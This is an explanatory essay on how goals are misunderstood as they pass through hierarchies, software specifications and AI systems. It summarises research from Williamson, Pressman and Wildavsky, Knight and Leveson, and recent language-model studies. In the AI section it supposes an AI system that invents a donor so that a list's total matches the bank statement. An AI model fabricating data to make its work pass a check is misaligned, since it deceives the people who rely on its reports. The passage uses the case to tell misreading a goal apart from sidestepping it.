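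### Where the loss comes from

The model assumes the loss at each level, and Williamson's reasons for assuming it lay outside the mathematics. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes him at length on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which people passed a story or drawing along a chain, each working from the previous person's version. Names and numbers seldom survived more than a few steps, and opinions turned into their opposites. Bartlett noted that people could be quite satisfied that they had passed on everything important. In one chain of eighteen people, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat.

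Bartlett's chains were harsher than most offices, where a subordinate can ask a question or look at the original document. Williamson's other reason, which does not depend on faulty copying, is that the head of a growing firm has no more time than before, so she must give each part of it less detailed instructions and take in less detail about it. For both reasons, he thought she would lose some control even if every subordinate shared her aims perfectly, and more if they did not.

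Two other writers of the period put more weight on officials' own aims. Gordon Tullock, an economist who had served in the American diplomatic service, argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that officials who want promotion adjust their reports, and the way they carry out orders, to suit themselves. He thought the head of a very large bureaucracy could make it do only a limited amount of coordinated work. Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), described a "leakage" of authority as each official uses his discretion partly for his own ends. Under his Law of Diminishing Control, which Williamson quoted from an earlier version, the people at the top have weaker control over an organisation as it grows.

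A fraction like *a* combines these causes. If a subordinate carries out 90 per cent of what his superior wanted, the missing tenth may be something he misunderstood, disliked or had no time for. Only the misunderstandings bear on Wentworth's claim. Economists after Williamson mostly studied dislike. In 1978 Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz built a model in which workers and supervisors shirk when nobody is watching, and found that whether extra levels limit a firm's size depends on how supervision works. In their model, there is no limit if employees cannot tell when someone is checking on them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dispute this, and Mookherjee judges that economists have not yet fully derived Williamson's loss from incentives.

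Researchers also disagree about whether anyone lower down can repair a loss. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that with effective monitoring a firm could grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy can never be more faithful than its original, and that an instruction garbled on its way to a manager is unlikely to reach the worker in its correct form. That would be right if everyone heard only from the person directly above, but the US Army expected soldiers to understand the intent of the commander two levels up, and a captain who knows what the brigade wanted can notice when the battalion's order departs from it. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* uses Williamson's model to simulate arrangements that might reduce the loss, including mentoring and a second hierarchy beside the first, in organisations of 3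 to 11 levels.

### Seventy agreements in Oakland

Government programmes can involve chains longer than any company's, because many of the people who must act do not work for one another. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, an American federal agency, set aside about $23 million for public works in Oakland, California, including a marine terminal and an aircraft hangar. It hoped to create about 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed black residents. Three years later it had spent only a small part of the money, and few of the jobs existed.

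The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied the programme in *Implementation* (1973). They found little open opposition to it, but they counted 30 points at which work could not continue without a decision, and 70 separate agreements that those decisions required. They then multiplied the probabilities of reaching each agreement. If each has a 95 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of getting all 70 is 0.95⁷⁰, or about 2.8 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is only 49 per cent. For a nine in ten chance of completing the programme, each agreement would need to be about 99.85 per cent certain.

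Plenty of programmes that need many agreements succeed, although by this reasoning almost none should. In 1982 the political scientist Elinor Bowen replied that the multiplication was sound but used only part of probability theory. Officials can ask again after a refusal, or settle several issues in one negotiation. Early agreements can also make later ones more likely, because people want to join something that seems to be working.

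Asking again greatly raises the chance of securing all 70 agreements. If each try at an agreement has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *m* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ. The chance of securing all 70 is that number raised to the 70th power.

| Chance at each try | One try each | Up to two tries | Up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 6 million | 5.7% | 57% |
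| 90% | 0.06% | 49% | 93% |
| 95% | 2.8% | 84% | 99% |
| 99% | 49% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Bundling also raises the chance of success. If officials settle the 70 issues in ten packages, each with a 95 per cent chance, they succeed 60 per cent of the time. A bandwagon, in which early agreements make later ones more likely, has a similar effect. If the first ten agreements each have a 95 per cent chance and the other 60 each have a 99.9 per cent chance, the overall chance is 56 per cent. In the extreme case, everyone watches the same mayor and decides the same way, so the 70 agreements amount to one and the chance is 95 per cent.

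These figures are as hypothetical as Pressman and Wildavsky's, and the outcome of a second request is rarely independent of the first. An official who refused because a law forbids the project will refuse again. Bowen's list also included reducing the policy so that fewer people have to agree to it. If each agreement has a 95 per cent chance, cutting the number needed from 70 to 30 raises the chance of getting them all from 2.8 to 21 per cent. But if officials drop the promise to hire unemployed people, the hangar gets built without achieving the policy's goal.

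*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) re-examined the model after Bowen and found no empirical basis for the probabilities used in it. It concluded that the model fits only one special case of programme implementation, and that successful programmes may need the organisations involved to depend on one another, which multiplying the probabilities ignores.

The Oakland count is also about consent more than comprehension. The harbour authority knew what the federal agency wanted but had its own reasons for delay. This matters for Bowen's best argument, which depends on repeated attempts, because people ask again when they know that they have failed. A manager can easily recognise a refusal, but a subordinate who has misunderstood says yes, so the manager has no reason to try again and the repeated attempts in the table never take place.

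### A little from everyone, or everything from one person

Williamson's model treats understanding as a quantity that shrinks slightly each time one person passes it to the next. Williamson assumed for simplicity that each person passes on the same share, and Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic, if applied to understanding, similarly makes the danger equal at every step. The mathematics doesn't require equal shares. If one handover preserves 90 per cent and the next 95, the two together preserve 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent. It is harder to say whether understanding behaves like a quantity at all.

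A message passed down through several people often turns into a different message, rather than losing a fixed share of its content at each step. In Bartlett's series of drawings, the owl had become a complete cat by the eighteenth. The charity's assistant would have scored close to 100 per cent on a test of the director's instructions, but he misunderstood their purpose. If he had passed the job through two more colleagues who followed his explanation perfectly, the list would have been just as useless, because they would have repeated his mistake.

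Gradual loss at each level and a single mistake inherited by everyone below can produce the same average result. Suppose each handover in the five-level firm of 10,000 workers either succeeds completely or, one time in ten, fails completely. Across many such firms, the average worker has the same 66 per cent chance of working towards the right goal. But a mistake by a foreman misdirects ten people, while a mistake by one of the ten managers just below the head misdirects a thousand. The thousand foremen will consistently make about a hundred mistakes between them. The ten senior managers will make none in about a third of such firms, and two or more in about a quarter. If the head of the firm misunderstood what the owners wanted, all 10,000 workers may be working towards the wrong goal, however efficiently they work.

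Removing a level of management helps when every level loses a little of the goal's meaning, but it doesn't fix a mistake made above the level removed. When mistakes happen near the top, the head of the firm would do better to spend an extra day with her ten senior managers than to spread that day over the whole hierarchy.

An inherited mistake can also grow, because people decide what to ask based on what they already believe. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated one boss and one worker who are both honest and willing. The boss gives orders and asks for information, each exchange adds a little noise, and she bases her next orders and questions on the answers. In eight of ten runs of 100 rounds, her control lasted for a while, then collapsed suddenly and permanently. In longer simulations, it always collapsed.

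The collapses in control appeared only after the researchers changed one assumption. In an earlier version of the model, the quality of the worker's answers fell in proportion to the quality of the boss's questions, and control varied without collapsing. The researchers considered that unrealistic and raised the relationship to the power of 1.2, citing experiments in which people distorted a message more when it made less sense to them. They say the model proves nothing, and it is best taken as an illustration of how a manager with a slightly false picture might ask questions that make that picture less accurate.

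### Forty-one programmers and one line of code

Ought is a research organisation interested in how far people and machines can solve hard problems piece by piece. Between September and November 2018, it ran an experiment in which people took turns working on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematics and a working program. Each player had ten minutes to work on a problem, using a shared document of notes and the code written so far. Then a new player, who had not seen any of this before, took over.

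The 103 programmers who volunteered worked for about 48 hours in total and solved four of the 40 problems they started. The organisers estimated that one of them working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours in total on a puzzle about numbers whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made substantial progress, but one line of the program marked the first digit of each number as absent instead of present, and the error was still there when the last player finished. Nobody could find it in ten minutes in a program that size. The organisers thought it probably contributed to the chain's failure, and good work by the other players did not reduce its effect. On another problem, after 13 attempts, the players' answer was wrong by only a hundred-millionth. They had preserved nearly everything by Williamson's measure,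 but the website accepts only the exact answer.

Players spent much of their time catching up. One recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read it. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a small job he could do without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Some players used their turns to tidy the notes for whoever came next. Ought found that this was among the more helpful things they could do, along with writing tests for parts of the program, but that people usually needed several attempts to get a feel for it.

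The organisers warned against drawing firm conclusions. They had no comparison group of people solving the same problems alone. Ought pointed out that some players could not have solved these problems under any conditions, so it is hard to tell which failures came from the handovers. The players were mostly strangers with little practice, and there were too few of them for 40 problems. An interim count of 281 turns averages about seven turns, or 70 minutes, per problem, and one person might well have failed at some of the puzzles in that time too. The organisers said only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person at problems of this kind.

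The experiment is also a poor model of an order passing down through managers. Every player could read the problem in its original wording, so nobody had to rely on a predecessor's account of the goal. The website would also check any answer immediately, so all 41 players in the longest chain knew that the problem was still unsolved, yet the mistake persisted through all of them.

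## Why the mistake goes unnoticed, and which checks catch it

In Ought's relay, a website rejected wrong answers to the puzzles. Most goals have no such check, so someone who hands over a goal needs another way to find out whether the listener has understood it, and asking "is that clear?" works badly.

### Agreement that is only apparent

Glinz and Fricker (2013), in *On shared understanding in software engineering*, call shared understanding *explicit* when it concerns something people have specified, normally in a document, and *implicit* when it concerns facts or assumptions nobody has specified. Either kind is *true* if the people mean the same thing and *false* if they only believe they do. Werner, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Lack of Shared Understanding of Non-Functional Requirements in Continuous Software Engineering*, describe the four combinations as quadrants, and the charity's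 donor list can illustrate each one.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | The director said "the calendar year", and both mean January to December. | Both agreed on "everyone who gave". She means each household once, and he means every gift. |
| **Implicit** | Nobody said that the names should be spelled correctly, but both expect it. | She takes it for granted that he knows about the letters. He takes it for granted that the list is for the auditors. |

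People ask questions when they notice they are unsure. An assistant with no idea what the list was for would probably ask. One who is wrongly sure it is for the auditors sees nothing to ask about, and the director takes his silence to mean he has understood. She can learn very little from it, because he would be silent whether he was right or wrong.

The questions he does ask can make things worse. If he asks whether gifts by cheque count, she says yes, which would be the answer whether the list was for auditors or for a mailing. They both become more confident that they understand each other, but they are no closer to meaning the same thing.

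Putting everything in writing would not solve this, because an explicit agreement can also be false, as it was for the officers who used "delay" in two senses. Glinz and Fricker ask how teams can rely on implicit understanding, not how to get rid of it. They call relevant knowledge that nobody has noticed *dark information*. The basement's lack of signal was dark information to everyone who worked on the nurse's app, and no one can ask about such information until it comes up.

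### Tests that repeat the mistake

Testing, like conversation, can miss a misunderstood goal, because testers usually check a program against its specification. If the specification is wrong, even a careful tester will require the wrong behaviour and pass a program that has it.

Mund, Femmer and colleagues (2017), in *Does Quality of Requirements Specifications matter?*, ran an experiment on this with 41 students at the Technical University of Munich. The researchers planted two errors in part of a real company's specification. One was an absurd instruction to show an error message when the data were complete and valid. The other was that an algorithm would check new records and then activate them, although the company wanted staff to approve each record by hand. The students had 45 minutes to write tests and could not ask questions.

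Students who received the correct version wrote correct tests on both points. Among those with the flawed version, 80 per cent noticed the absurd error message, but only 47 per cent wrote a test for the right behaviour. Nobody noticed the error about approving records, and every test on that point was wrong.

Just beforehand, half of the students had heard a briefing on the system's purpose and how the company worked. The briefing included the correct behaviour on both points, and students could ask questions at the end. It did not help any student catch the error about approving records. On the error message, 50 per cent of the briefed students wrote a correct test, against 44 per cent of the others. These percentages fit only 15 scored answers, six of them from briefed students, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

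This comes close to the situation Wentworth described. Some of the briefed students may have remembered the briefing but assumed that the document overruled it. Their tests would then be just as wrong, though from deference rather than misunderstanding. Mund and colleagues expect long experience of a company to protect a tester better than a briefing would, but they did not study people with that experience.

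### Unclear wording did less harm than clear mistakes

Much of the advice in guides to writing specifications is about clarity, and one common rule is to avoid negative statements. Mund and colleagues tested this rule in the same experiment by rewriting five requirements. For example, they changed "the user may only select one company at a time" to "the user cannot select more than one company at a time".

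The negative versions did not lead to more wrong tests. When students covered the requirement, they tested it correctly 93 per cent of the time with negative wording and 90 per cent with positive wording. They left the requirement out more often when it was negative (51 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent when it was positive), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

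Negation is a mild fault, and the result may not extend to worse ones. In an earlier experiment, members of the same team found that passive sentences made requirements harder to understand. Still, an awkward sentence plausibly does limited damage, because the reader notices the difficulty and slows down or asks somebody, whereas a clear but false sentence gives the reader no such warning.

Talking also makes up for poor documents. The researchers surveyed people at a large company headquartered in Germany and asked how they had learned the requirements of their latest project. People used meetings in 29 of the 31 projects, private conversations in 27 and a written specification in 23. But the 11 respondents who had not helped to specify the requirements were more likely to call the document their main source. Most were people such as programmers and architects, who come to the work later.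 If this small group is typical, the people who depend most on the document are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

A manager who distrusts one reading of a document could ask several teams to work from it separately and see where their results differ. Engineers have used a form of this idea, called *N-version programming*, in aircraft and railway signals. N teams write the same program independently, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. The method depends on the versions rarely failing together.

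Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that belief. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another. They could email questions to the researchers, but they asked few.

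Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran them all on a million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program from an earlier study. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. A program with that failure rate has an 87 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests, since 0.9993²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

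If program *i* fails with probability *pᵢ*, and the programs fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

The chance that exactly one fails is

*P*₁ = *P*₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂/(1 − *p*₂) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)]

If *P*₀ is the chance that no program fails and *P*₁ the chance that exactly one does, the chance that two or more fail together is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about research of this kind, puts the expected number of shared failures at 127 in the million tests. The actual number was 1,255, about a hundred standard deviations higher. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

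The pattern is clearer in individual pairs of programs. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 of the 1,000,000 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on 936. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to fail together on about 0.3 inputs (323 × 936 / 1,000,000). They failed together on 323, so the Irvine program failed every time the Virginia one did, although their programmers worked on opposite sides of the country.

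### What the students had in common

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the students' programs, about half of which involved two or more programs. They did not think the students had all misread the same sentences. In their opinion, none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity or defect in the specification.

Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can disagree in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Other students had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student tested for only one of these. All of them understood what the program was for but lacked some numerical analysis or geometry. They had no reason to send a question, because they did not know anything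 was missing.

Programs with different mistakes could also fail together. In a 1990 analysis of the faults, Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson traced some of the shared failures to unusual inputs that caused trouble in several parts of the problem at once.

The experiment is therefore poor evidence that independent readers misunderstand a goal in the same way. Its designers had rewritten the specification after an earlier study exposed ambiguities in it, which is more care than most explanations receive. They also could not have detected a wrong goal, because the reference program followed the same requirements. If the specification had described the wrong missile, all 28 programs could still have agreed. Voas, a software researcher, later simulated errors in specifications to find which parts would make several versions fail identically if those parts were slightly wrong or misread.

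Independent work does expose mistakes that only some people make. According to the published counts, at least one program failed on 16,461 inputs, and on 92 per cent of these only one did. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any input, so comparing all the outputs would have revealed a disagreement every time. Voting among just three programs also helped, cutting the failure rate from about 700 in a million to about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million.

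### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, rejected the result, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. About five years after the first report, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the critics' objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

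Avizienis argued that the experiment had measured only a "casual programming process" and that a disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed less often than the programs in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates had been published. In one of Kelly's experiments there, the average program failed on 27 per cent of inputs, though Knight and Leveson acknowledged that he may have chosen difficult inputs. They also said that nobody had shown that stricter methods reduce shared failures.

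The critics cited a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, which found only one identical pair among 82 faults before the programs were accepted and one more pair afterwards. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They had stronger evidence from a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which used a development method close to UCLA's. That study, whose team included Kelly, also found that the programs did not fail independently.

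Avizienis and Lyu also thought that a problem with a six-page specification left little room for programs to differ. Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA's specification ran to 64 pages because it told programmers which algorithms to use, and that this had made the programs nearly the same. If Knight and Leveson were right, a manager who adds detail to a specification also makes it less useful to compare what separate teams produce from it.

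Joseph objected that a vote gives a wrong answer only when the programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has still failed to do its job. That is true of a missile defence system. But Joseph has a point if the aim is only to discover a misunderstanding, because two different wrong answers are a sign of a problem.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence. They concluded that the independence assumption failed for this one problem, not that N-version programming never works, which is a narrower claim than their critics made out. Cai, Lyu and Vouk later analysed a further set of programs in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* and still called the matter debatable.

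Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have since repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. According to the blog Shape of Code, agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs from the 1986 specification, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 6 in Pascal, 57 in Python and 6 in Rust. The tests found 426, 424 and 424. The similar totals suggest that the choice of language had little to do with the shared mistakes. The blog's author writes that people often blame the common specification, but knows of no published study that tests this.

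### How many gaps people could have avoided

Werner and colleagues looked for misunderstandings in the records of three software companies with 40 to 100 employees each. They studied *non-functional requirements*, which concern how well a system works rather than what it does, and which are easy to leave unstated. For instance, a shop's website might have to stay up during a sale or keep customers' addresses private.

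The researchers counted *rework*, meaning tasks that existed only because somebody had to redo or repair earlier work. They narrowed the companies' records in several steps:

- The three companies had 30,503 tasks on file.
- Of these, 19,060 belonged to projects whose staff were available to talk.
- Staff had closed 2,522 of those within the previous 12 months.
- The researchers thought that 348 of these looked like rework, and had time to discuss 174 with the companies.
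- The companies confirmed that 41 of the 174 were rework caused by a lack of shared understanding of a non-functional requirement.

A developer and a manager from each company then reviewed its tasks with two researchers. They judged that the company could have avoided the gap in 32 of the 41 cases (78 per cent) by acting before the rework arose. Werner and colleagues call these gaps *accidental*. The other nine were *essential*, meaning that people could have learned what was missing only by building something and seeing what happened.

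The 78 per cent figure is a judgement made in hindsight, when the missing fact was already known and prevention looked easy. It also covers only gaps that someone had noticed and paid to repair. In many cases the companies had not realised what these gaps cost them until the researchers asked. The count leaves out misunderstandings that remain in a product and misunderstandings about what the product is for.

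The participants could name more than one cause per task. They mentioned a fast pace of change in 33 of the 41 tasks, a lack of knowledge about the customer's field in 29, and poor communication in 15. If they were right, better explaining alone would have prevented fewer than half of these gaps. When asked what would have helped, they suggested shared development standards in 22 cases and better communication and documentation in 19.

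None of the three companies actively tried to build a shared understanding. They usually built one after something had gone wrong, such as a service failure or a complaint from an important customer. In one case, the developers learned how differently customers were using the product only after a customer loaded far more data into it than the developers had ever tried.

### A check for each stage

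A company can use several checks to find misunderstandings sooner. Each check tests a different one of the five stages that a goal passes through. The table shows what each might have caught in two earlier examples.

| Stage | Check | The donor list | The nurse's app |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Developers watch users at work | The assistant watches the volunteer print straight from the file. | A programmer on the nurse's rounds sees the signal disappear. |
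| The words | Worked examples in the specification | The director writes out what she wants for a couple with two accounts. | Nobody thinks to include a visit without a signal. |
| The understanding | Back-brief | The assistant says that his total will match the bank statement, and she asks why that matters. | The programmer says that the app will fetch the entries from the server, and the manager sees nothing wrong. |
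| The work | Prototype | The director reads ten sample letters and finds one to a man who has died. | The manager tries it in the office, where it works. |
| The check | Early delivery | The volunteer posts 20 letters first, and one complaint arrives instead of many. | The first nurses to use it find the empty list, perhaps after a second dose. |

In a *back-brief*, the listener explains the task and their plan in their own words before starting. This takes little effort, and it can reveal a misunderstood purpose if the listener gives the reasons for the plan. An assistant who only repeats "calendar year, cheques included, by Friday" does not show whether they understood the purpose. Even a full account covers only the situation both people expect, and the captains in Shattuck's study still diverged from their commanders after briefing back their plans. Asking "what would you do if...?" can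 test the listener's understanding of other situations. The exercise with 49 army teams used this method, and subordinates' answers moved closer to their leaders', though there was no control group.

Worked examples replace a general phrase with particular cases and the right answer for each. They reveal a misunderstanding only if it leads to a wrong answer in at least one of those cases. In the Michigan diner problem, the wrong method and the right one gave the same answer for 45 lunches. For 50 lunches, the wrong method would have given six and the right one five. Knight and Leveson gave every student 15 sets of inputs with the expected outputs, and the finished programs still contained 45 faults. The programs might have had more faults without the examples, but no group worked without them, so there is no comparison to confirm this.

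A *prototype* is a rough version that people can try before anyone builds the real thing. It helps most with wishes that the person asking can't put into words but will recognise on sight. But some qualities don't show in a short trial. At one company that Werner and colleagues studied, product managers trusted themselves to feel if something was wrong before a release. The researchers point out that nobody can judge by feel how a system will behave with thousands of customers.

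Early delivery tests assumptions by putting a working part into real use. All three companies released software often for this reason, yet feedback could still take weeks. When one of them connected its product to another firm's service, the whole system slowed down badly, and so much else was changing that the cause took a few weeks to find. Werner and colleagues suspect that rapid releases made understanding of non-functional requirements worse because new features took priority, but a study of three companies with no comparison group cannot establish that.

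Some companies combine these checks. For *A Case Study of Building Shared Understanding of Non-Functional Requirements*, Okpara, Werner and colleagues (2022) spent three months with a fully remote Canadian firm of 29 people. Its projects began with a meeting where customers or their representatives could see designs and demonstrations, and continued with meetings every week or two to check the work against what they wanted. The study used observation and 11 interviews, so it describes these practices but doesn't measure how many misunderstandings they prevented. Two years earlier, Werner and colleagues had written that no empirical study had measured the effects of shared understanding of non-functional requirements.

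Of the five checks, only watching users at work can reveal a fact before anyone has built anything or thought to mention it. The evidence for this check is mostly what developers say. In the field study by Curtis and his colleagues, the designers who stood out were those who knew the customer's field, and a developer at one of the three small companies said that new staff needed to know how people were going to use the product. But users may behave differently when watched and hide the unofficial shortcuts that Devos described.

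An observer also has to be present when the problem occurs. About one home in ten on the nurse's rounds has no signal, so a programmer who joins her for ten visits has a 65 per cent chance of seeing the problem (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and needs 22 visits for a 90 per cent chance. If only one home in a thousand had no signal, the chance of seeing it in 22 visits would be about 2 per cent. Wentworth makes the stronger claim that watching a system cannot reveal an omission that nobody knows to look for.

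## How AI systems misread or sidestep what they are asked to do

Suppose the charity's director gives the donor list to an AI system instead of her assistant. The system might misread the goal as the assistant did, treating the job as a list for auditors and keeping the dead donors. Or it might sidestep a goal it can describe correctly. If the total did not match the bank statement, for example, it might add an invented donor to close the gap, although it would say, if asked, that the director would not want this.

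Only the first failure resembles the one Wentworth described. A better explanation can help with that failure, but explaining again does little when the system can already tell the director what she wants. The finished list may not show which failure occurred, because it is wrong either way. Researchers tell the two apart by asking the system about the goal or reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. Here, a system grasps a goal if it describes the goal correctly in those answers or that reasoning, whatever else understanding might involve.

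Most of the systems in these studies are *language models*, programs that learn to produce text, including replies to instructions, from large amounts of existing text. A *prompt* is the text of the instructions. An *agent* is a language model that can also act, for example by editing files or running programs.

### What a prompt leaves out

An instruction is *underspecified* if several results would satisfy it but only some are wanted. A company that builds a travel adviser on a language model might tell it to be friendly, to ask about budgets and not to take bookings. If the prompt doesn't mention visas, the adviser may plan a customer's week in China without telling her she needs a visa.

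Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models fill such gaps correctly. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: advising travellers, explaining code and writing product descriptions. Some came from prompts published by developers, and a language model suggested others. Each prompt in the main experiment stated ten of the requirements, and the researchers checked the replies against all 20.

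In 41 per cent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. That share was highest, at 71 per cent, for format requirements such as opening with a summary, and lowest, at 23 per cent, for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning about the weather. The missing signal in the nurse's basement would belong to the second group.

Developers seem to be poor judges of what they need to tell a model. When Yang and colleagues left out requirements taken from published prompts, the models still met 65 per cent of them. Many of the developers' instructions therefore covered things the models would have done without being told.

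The models also met unstated requirements less consistently than stated ones. Their success with unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another, and it could change when a developer replaced the model. One update of OpenAI's GPT-4o made it 48 per cent less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A company that had always received skimmable text without asking for it would have had no warning of the change.

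Stating every requirement also had a drawback, because models met each one less often when the prompt contained many. They met a requirement 98.7 per cent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met each one 85 per cent of the time on average, and a smaller model, Llama 3.3, 80 per cent. If misses were independent, a reply would meet all 19 requirements 78 per cent of the time at the first rate (0.987¹⁹), but only 4.6 per cent of the time at GPT-4o's (0.85¹⁹). Real misses probably cluster, so 4.6 per cent is likely to be too low, but a reply that met all 19 would still have been unusual.

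These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may well handle longer lists, so the experiment can't show where the limit is now. Yang and colleagues kept a requirement even if only one of three people thought it important, so some of the omissions would have bothered few users.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People usually ask for something, look at the reply and then add what they forgot. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reach the same answer when they get the same information bit by bit instead of all at once.

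In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours. When the problem is split across several messages, the first asks only how long he needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and later ones supply the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will give three hours and then have to revise it.

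The researchers divided 600 instructions in this way, across six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. They ran each instruction ten times on each of 15 models, with another model simulating the user. For comparison, they also gave each model the original instruction in one message and, separately, the divided pieces as a single bulleted list.

On average, models scored 39 per cent lower when they received the pieces one at a time than when they received the original instruction. When they received all the pieces at once in a bulleted list, they kept 95 per cent of their original score, so the rewording explains very little of the drop. The conversation ended as soon as a model gave a correct answer, so models often had several tries in the divided version and still did worse.

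The models mainly became less reliable. Their best runs got 16 per cent worse, while the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on their own earlier attempts. Teachers made a similar mistake when they settled on a familiar reading of a new policy. However, a model's first answer stays in the text it is working from, which may be why it has so much influence.

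The models' high scores when they received the whole instruction at once may matter more for Wentworth's claim. GPT-4o averaged 93 per cent on four of the tasks, which is evidence that willing and capable systems can usually solve a problem stated in full. However, the researchers took their instructions from standard tests, whose problems are chosen to contain all the information a solver needs and to have answers a computer can mark. In the terms used for the Warsaw landing, meeting S was the same as meeting R, because a problem like the snowball one has no unstated purpose.

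*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes this explanation. It objects mainly that Laban's simulated users were passive and never corrected a model's wrong assumption. A real person who read "three hours" might reply that the snowballs were melting. In the paper's own experiments, performance recovered substantially when a program rewrote the user's messages to make the intention clearer before the model answered. The paper attributes much of the failure to the gap between what users write and what they mean, but under either explanation the system misreads a goal.

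Later results for GPT-5, a stronger model than any of Laban's 15, are mixed. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' follow-up questions in 238 medical conversations. GPT-5's score fell from 75 out of 100 on the first question to 59 on the next, while GPT-4o's fell from 58 to 50, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 17 points to 9. Follow-up questions may simply be harder, and unlike Laban's experiment, this one had no version that supplied all the information at the start. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether models could still find and use earlier evidence as a conversation grew. GPT-5 succeeded at all three stages in 76 of 100 cases, while the open models, which anyone can download, deteriorated much more.

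Models therefore still do worse after the first message on some tasks, but how much worse depends on the task and the model. None of these results shows whether Laban's 39 per cent drop would recur with GPT-5 or later models.

### Agents that could ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether coding agents ask for information they lack. It used 500 reports of real faults in open-source software, each with tests that show whether a repair works. A language model rewrote every report as a vague summary, mostly by removing code and error messages. Another model played the user, answering only from the full report and saying so when the report did not contain the answer.

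When the agents had to ask questions, every model repaired more faults than from the summary alone, in one case 74 per cent more. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its success rate with the full report, Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 80 per cent, DeepSeek-V2 59 per cent and Llama 3.1 54 per cent.

Without encouragement, the agents almost never asked questions. In a second experiment, the researchers gave each agent either the full report or the summary and told it that it could ask questions. The wording of this instruction ranged from a mild invitation to ask if anything was unclear to a statement that asking was critical to success.

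| Model | Mild: asked when information was missing | Mild: asked when nothing was missing | Strong: asked when information was missing | Strong: asked when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
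| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 3.1 asked questions about as often when it did not need to as when it did, so the user could not judge the quality of the report from its questions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked any, although it repairs faults about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 when it has the full report. A model can evidently be good at a task without being good at noticing what information is missing.

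The agents also asked different kinds of questions. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and then asked about four things they could not find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that a person reporting a bug would not know. When the researchers forced Qwen 3 Coder to ask questions, it asked six on average, some of which it could have answered by reading the code. Even when the user told it which files to change, it sometimes searched for them anyway.

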